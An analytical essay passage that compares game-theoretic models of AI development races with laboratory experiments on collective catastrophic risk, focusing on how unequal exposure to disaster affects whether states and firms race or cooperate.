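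Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. If each firm releases a model only some time after building it, a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed, and the rival could not erase that lead by racing in response. With the figures above and a hazard that stays constant beyond the safety threshold, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At hazards above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to a firm's internal research, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

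Information therefore helps here, whereas it did harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. The difference is probably that the teams in that paper's model commit to a safety level only once. They can use knowledge of a rival's position to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward restraint or respond to a breach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also studies firms for which stopping is permanent and only further development adds danger. It quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, even firms that would support a joint pause can race until disaster is certain if each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped. They also race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Faster detection can backfire when firms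 trust each other only moderately, because each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

### A disaster that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, also assuming that both players bear the whole disaster. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

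- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice.

Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.9, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200 and the winner takes everything. A player would rather lead than follow for any prize above 11.1. But after counting its own expected loss from disaster, a player gains from deployment only if the prize is above 33.3, and the two players together gain only if it is above 55.6. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, here from 11.1 to 33.3, the "suicide region". If the disaster cost each player 2,000 instead of 200, the region would extend to 233. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026),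 in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A shared disaster can deter a state only if the state's restraint makes the disaster less likely. Tan's result depends on restraint having no such effect. If one player holds back, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes a careless system less likely to win. Tan points to a similar contrast with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the disaster would be bad enough. That model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's players are already near the end of one.

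Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make developers post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster, or 400 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of 40 per cent of it, neither player would deploy until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined.

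Bova and colleagues study prize-sharing in the older model, where it reduces enmity. Suppose that firms promise to donate half of any enormous profits from AI, and that each considers a rival's donations only a fifth as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.9 would then effectively fall to 0.5. They find that firms gain most from joining such a scheme when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could break its promise.

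### When one state is partly protected

In all of these models, every player has the same exposure to the disaster. To illustrate what happens when exposure varies, suppose that racing brings a state a gain of 10 but adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which a fully exposed state would lose 200. A state with exposure *e* then expects to lose 0.1 × *e* × 200 = 20*e* by racing. A fully exposed state (*e* = 1) expects to lose 20 and refrains, while a state with exposure below 0.5 expects to lose less than 10 and races.

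The table shows what happens if state A races and state B does not.

| A's exposure | B's exposure | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | A's net result | Net result for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 20 | +4 | −16 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | +4 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | +6 | +2 |

With exposures of 0.3 and 1, A races for a gain of 10 even though the two states together expect to lose 26. B would pay up to 20 to stop A from racing, and A would accept anything above 4, so both could gain from a deal. But A would have to prove that it had stopped, and B might not want to reward a threat.

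If both states can race, and each adds ten percentage points of risk, full exposure keeps both of them out of the race. At an exposure of 0.3, each races whatever the other does, and each ends with a payoff of 10 − 12 = −2. Partial protection creates the same trap that herders face on an open pasture. Below an exposure of 0.25, there is no trap because both states gain even if both race.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that once states take existential risk into account, they all prefer coordinated restraint to a race, even if the possible gains are extremely unequal. In the example, this holds for the fully exposed states but not for a state with an exposure of 0.3, which gets 4 by racing alone and nothing if both hold back. Without a payment from B, such a state would have no reason to prefer restraint.

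### True and believed exposure

A government decides whether to race based on the exposure it believes it has, but its people's losses depend on their true exposure. Suppose A is fully exposed but trusts its defences and believes its exposure is 0.3. It races, expecting to gain 4, but loses 10 on average, and B loses another 20. The opposite mistake does less harm in this case. If A believes it is fully exposed when its true exposure is 0.3, it refrains and misses an expected gain of 4, but B is spared an expected loss of 20.

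Uncertainty about whether a shield will work can also be enough to keep a state from racing. If the shield would reduce A's exposure to 0.3 but might fail completely, A should race only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure the shield will work. A government can't easily test this, and contained incidents like the break-ins of 2026 could make it overconfident.

Whether a state races can also depend on what it thinks its rival believes. In the Trust world, two fully exposed states that both understand the danger may still race if each suspects that the other feels protected. An American programme to make the country resilient might therefore worry Beijing even if American officials privately doubted that it would work. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how harmful a disaster would be to future work.

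### Which results survive unequal exposure

Enmity still makes races more dangerous, but protecting a team from the disaster has the same effect. *Racing to the Precipice* measures enmity by how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so halving a team's exposure to the disaster in effect doubles its enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the second team has an enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.75. Halving the second team's exposure lowers this to 0.375 and raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 62.5 per cent, even though the leader is as exposed as before.

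Roussel and colleagues' four worlds also remain possible, but one value of *C* no longer determines which world the states are in, because each state now has its own cost, equal to its exposure times *C*. If *C* is 3, evenly matched states are in the Trust world when both are fully exposed. If A's exposure falls to 0.5, its cost is 1.5, just below the threshold of 1.6, so it races whatever B does. B then races too, because its cost of 3 is far below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone. If *C* were 12 and A's exposure 0.1, A would race while B paused. This is the Subversion world, which cannot occur between evenly matched states in the original model.

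In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race if the other does, but only if both prefer pacing together to racing together. A firm that expected to lose only half its profits in a disaster would act roughly as if the hazard were half as high. A hazard of 0.8 would then count as 0.4, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so the threat of a race would not restrain the firm. Better monitoring would not restrain it either, but would still help two firms that were both exposed enough to want a pause.

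Tan's cancellation is the most robust of these results. Tan assumes that both players would lose the same amount in a disaster and leaves unequal losses to future research, but the cancellation holds either way, because each player compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, and its own loss appears in both. The result does require that a rival's failure hurt a player as much as its own failure would. If a state would lose only 50 instead of 200 in a disaster that began abroad, following would partly protect it, and it would lead only for a prize above 27.8, up from 11.1. Less exposure to other countries' accidents can therefore make a state more careful about causing one itself.

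Greater exposure can make a state race harder. Tan shows this with players who each believe their own system is safer than their rival's. If a state thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, letting the rival go first adds 20 to its expected loss. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. For a state with an exposure of 0.25, waiting would add only 5 to its expected loss, and it would deploy first only for a prize above 5.6.

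Tan's liability payment is twice the cost of a disaster only because there are two players and both are fully exposed. With exposures of 0.3 and 1, the leader would have to put up 260 instead of 400. This counts only the countries in the race, so a court that wanted developers to weigh the whole harm would have to add the losses of every other country the disaster would reach.

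## What experiments show when losses are shared unequally

In the models above, a state that expects to lose little from a disaster does little to prevent it. People in laboratory games are often more generous. Experimenters usually give the members of a small group some money and let them spend it on protection against a shared loss. Most participants are students, and they rarely stand to lose more than about €40.

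### Weakest-link games in large groups and in pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest effort decides the outcome for everyone. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

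Choosing less than everyone else lowered a player's own pay, so nobody could gain by free riding. Even so, the lowest effort fell to 1 in every large group within a few rounds. When the same two people played together repeatedly, and each had to be confident in only one partner instead of fourteen, most pairs settled on 7.

All the players had the same stakes, so doubt about the others was enough by itself to make the large groups fail. Two governments that only have to trust each other are more like the pairs, while the large groups are a better comparison when any one of twenty developers can cause a disaster.

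Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, which supported the theory of aggregation rules, also used pairs. When players took turns under the best-shot rule, where only the largest effort counts, the first player learned to contribute little or nothing and the second usually contributed enough for both. So the burden can be very uneven even between players with identical stakes, if one can commit to contributing nothing before the other decides.

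### A target and a shared loss

Most later studies of shared catastrophe adapt a game by Milinski and colleagues (2008). Six students receive €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without talking to one another. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. The experimenters ran ten groups at each of three probabilities.

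| Chance of losing everything | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects to keep if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that a successful fund also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, which gave players who cared about the climate another reason to contribute. This did little to help once the risk of losing everything was 50 per cent. If we treat that risk as an exposure of one half, the game suggests that cooperation collapses when everyone's exposure falls together. At 10 per cent, the players were right not to pay, since protection cost them more than it was worth.

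The failures at 90 per cent are harder to explain, because all six players would have gained by succeeding. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes them mainly to the ban on communication. If the players could sign a treaty under which each paid €20, nobody would have a reason to leave it. If one player left, the other five could pay €84 between them and leave the outsider to pay the last €36. The outsider would end up with €4, the same as it would expect from letting the disaster happen, and €16 less than it would have kept inside the treaty.

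This threat is weaker against a player with less to lose. If one player's chance of losing everything were 45 per cent instead of 90, that player could expect to keep €22 by paying nothing and letting the group fail, so they would pay at most €18. The other five would have to pay €20.40 each, which is still far better than a disaster. In this example, lower exposure shifts part of the cost onto the others, and the group still reaches the target.

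Communication seems to help groups reach the target. Tavoni and colleagues (2011) ran a version of the game with and without non-binding pledges. Pledges raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent in groups with equal wealth, and from 20 to 60 per cent in groups with unequal wealth. In an article for LSE, Tavoni writes that inequality makes a collective target harder to reach, especially when players can't communicate.

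### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett predicted that cooperation would collapse if players didn't know this, and he tested the prediction with Astrid Dannenberg. Barrett's lecture slides, also titled *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, describe the game. Each of ten players has £11 to spend on units of protection and another £20 that they can't spend. A player's first ten units cost 10p each and the next ten cost £1 each. For every unit that anyone buys, each of the ten players receives 5p. If the group buys fewer than 150 units, each player loses £15.

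Each player ends with £32.50 if everyone buys 15 units, and with £16 if nobody buys any. When the group has just enough units, a player who buys one fewer saves £1 but loses £15, so the threshold alone gives each player a reason to keep to the agreement.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, buying one unit fewer still saves a player £1 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That added risk costs the player 15p on average, and the player also loses the 5p that the unit would have returned, leaving a net gain of 80p. The group as a whole loses £2 in benefits to save that £1, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

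When players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Twenty groups faced an uncertain threshold, and for half of them the size of the loss was uncertain too. Disaster remained certain for sixteen of the twenty groups, and the other four lowered its probability only to 93, 91, 86 and 80 per cent.

A better estimate of the threshold would help only if it were very precise. With these payoffs, the last unit is worth its £1 price only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 units, so narrowing it from 100 units to 20 would not be enough. A player who would lose a quarter as much in a disaster would need the range to be narrower than about four units, so unequal exposure and an uncertain threshold make each other worse.

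Nobody knows how capable or how carelessly built an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model. But exceeding that limit would not in itself cause a disaster, so other states would have to enforce it.

### When some players lose more than others

*Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2021) reports the experiment closest to the question of unequal exposure. It involved 510 students at two German universities, in 85 groups of six. Each group had €240 in total and needed to collect €120 over ten rounds. A group that failed faced a two in three chance of a disaster. In the equal groups, a disaster took 75 per cent of each player's remaining money. In the groups with unequal losses, it took 90 per cent from three players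 and 60 per cent from the other three.

Only 38 per cent of the equal groups reached the target, compared with 67 per cent of the groups with unequal losses, although the researchers had expected the equal groups to do best. If inequality made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred. With 21 groups of each kind, the gap is six groups. This is decent evidence that unequal losses need not harm cooperation, but weaker evidence that they help.

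In successful groups, the less exposed players paid 48 per cent of the total, or about €20 each, although avoiding the disaster was worth only €16 to them on average. Their generosity also mattered a great deal to whether a group succeeded. In the first round, the less exposed players gave considerably more in groups that later succeeded than in groups that later failed, while the more exposed players gave similar amounts in both.

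Waichman and colleagues suggest that inequality makes people more forgiving. When all players are identical, an equal split is the obvious fair rule, and players may refuse to make up for anyone who breaks it. When losses differ, a player who contributes less may seem to have an excuse. The results fit this explanation: among groups that could still reach the target in the last round, 61 per cent of those with equal losses did so, compared with 87 per cent of those with unequal losses.

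Forgiveness works here because the payments add up. It would achieve much less if any careless developer could cause a disaster.

The design also kept the group's average exposure the same. Avoiding disaster was worth €20 to each player in the equal groups, and €24 or €16 in the unequal ones, so it was worth €120 to the group in both cases. A shield would lower the average. If it cut the losses of three players in an equal group from 75 to 60 per cent and left the others at 75, avoiding disaster would be worth only €108 to the group, less than the €120 it costs. Waichman and colleagues tested uneven exposure, but cooperation did suffer when Milinski and colleagues reduced exposure for everyone.

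How much a group gains by preventing a loss may matter more than how unequally the loss is shared. In the experiment by Waichman and colleagues, successful groups earned no more on average than a group that contributed nothing. In a pilot study with a higher payoff for success, nearly every group succeeded, whether or not its members were equal. If states believed they would lose far more in a disaster than they would give up to prevent it, and knew what prevention required, differences in exposure might hardly affect whether they cooperated.

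### When the less exposed are also richer

Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) studied players who differed in wealth, and in some groups also in risk. Cooperation collapsed when the poorer players faced the greater risk, because the richer players, who were safer, contributed a smaller share of their money. Groups did considerably better when the richer players faced the greater risk.

Later experiments have not reproduced the collapse. Waichman and colleagues also ran groups in which the poorer players would lose more, and these did no worse than the others. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues mention a study by Reindl (2022) of 42 groups of four in Vienna. Players lost a fixed sum if they missed the target, and could announce their intentions twice. All the groups in which the poorer players had more to lose reached the target.

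The table shows the share of groups that reached the target. It includes Brown and Kroll (2017), which varied wealth but not exposure, and the groups without pledges from Tavoni and colleagues' study.

| Experiment | Equal players | Unequal wealth | Unequal exposure | Poorer players more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues | 50% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% | Not tested alone | Considerably lower |
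| Brown and Kroll | 60% | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% | 67% | 59% |
| Reindl | 80% | 73% | 64% | 100% |

No arrangement does best or worst in every experiment. Reindl had only ten or eleven groups of each kind, so the difference between 80 and 100 per cent is just two groups. The announcements may also partly explain the high success rate, since pledges helped unequal groups in Tavoni's experiment. These results suggest that inequality sometimes lowers cooperation, most plausibly when richer players are also safer and can't discuss who should pay.

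If that pattern holds for states, the effect of a shield depends on who builds it. A rich country that runs its banks and power grid on AI may be more exposed than a poor one that uses little. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' groups did better when their rich members were the more exposed. By protecting itself, the rich country could move the world towards the arrangement in which those groups did worst, with the poor more exposed than the rich.

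### Safety by luck, by merit and by purchase

The reason a player is safer may matter too. Malthouse and colleagues recruited 164 adults online, mostly in Britain and the United States, and put them in groups of four. Everyone received £10, and each group had to contribute £24 in total over ten rounds. If a group failed, two of its members had a 50 per cent chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90 per cent chance. In some groups a lottery decided who got the lower risk, and in others it went to the two people who scored highest on an arithmetic test.

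Seventy-six per cent of groups succeeded when a lottery decided players' risk, compared with 40 per cent when the test did. Both kinds of player tended to give more under the lottery, especially in the early rounds. The experiment had no groups with equal risk, so it can't show whether inequality itself helped or hurt.

This evidence suggests that a remote island protected by geography may be easier to bring into an agreement than a country that has spent heavily on its defences and feels it has earned its safety. Applying results from an arithmetic test to countries is a large extrapolation, but they give some reason to think that shielding affects a country's willingness to cooperate as well as its exposure.

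As in the German experiment, the safer players paid almost as much as the others, an average of £5.18 against £5.54. A safer player who paid nothing would keep £5 on average even if the group failed, but would keep only £4 after paying an equal share of £6. Yet only 3 of the 82 safer players paid nothing. Malthouse and colleagues suggest that the other 79 paid because they disliked the gamble or felt compassion for the players at greater risk.

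Before the game, however, a third of the players named "fair" payments that would have left the group short of its target, and players tended to think that people in their own position should pay less. The University of Warwick's *When fairness is not enough* reports a similar result from an earlier game with 240 participants and unequal wealth.

Bargaining experiments also show both generosity and difficulty in reaching agreement. In *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining*, Mahajan, Kline and Tingley (2022) found that less vulnerable players made more generous offers and did not exploit their partners' weakness. But according to Malthouse and colleagues, players with unequal vulnerability in that experiment reached agreement less often than players with equal vulnerability.

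In all these games the experimenter fixed each player's exposure, whereas a state can spend money to protect itself. The University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out* describes a game closer to this choice, in which two rich and two poor students could put money into a solution that protected the whole group or one that protected only themselves. The study found that private solutions can draw money away from more efficient shared ones and leave the poorer players unprotected. So people who contribute generously when a shared solution is their only option may contribute less when they can also buy private protection.

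### From students to governments

A student who pays €20 to protect strangers gives away their own money, but a government spends its citizens' money and has to justify the expense to them. Voters may accept that their country should pay its share, but they may be less forgiving than Waichman's players if a rival pays less. In an experiment by Brick and Visser (2015), groups failed more often when players represented their own country and knew its wealth and vulnerability than when they chose without knowing which country they would be. Charness and Sutter (2012), reviewing experiments on joint decisions, found that groups tend to act more selfishly than individuals. The generosity of less exposed players is therefore probably the laboratory finding that applies least well to states.

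The small number of players is more encouraging. Only a few states can build frontier AI, and they can negotiate for years, whereas Milinski's students could not talk to each other. These states also deal with one another repeatedly. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two Spanish experiments in which groups of six played once a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group that spent fewer than 300 points on protection risked losing that day's earnings. The group could try again the next day, which states could not do after an irreversible loss of control.

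Larger stakes could make governments more careful than students, as the German pilot study suggests. But the players in these experiments knew how likely the disaster was and how much each would lose, while governments disagree about both.

The games also leave out most of what makes AI attractive. Malthouse and colleagues point out that their players could refuse to pay but could not directly make others worse off. A player who held back money kept a few pounds and gained no power over the rest of the group. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether states would share the cost of safety research than about whether they would give up an AI race.
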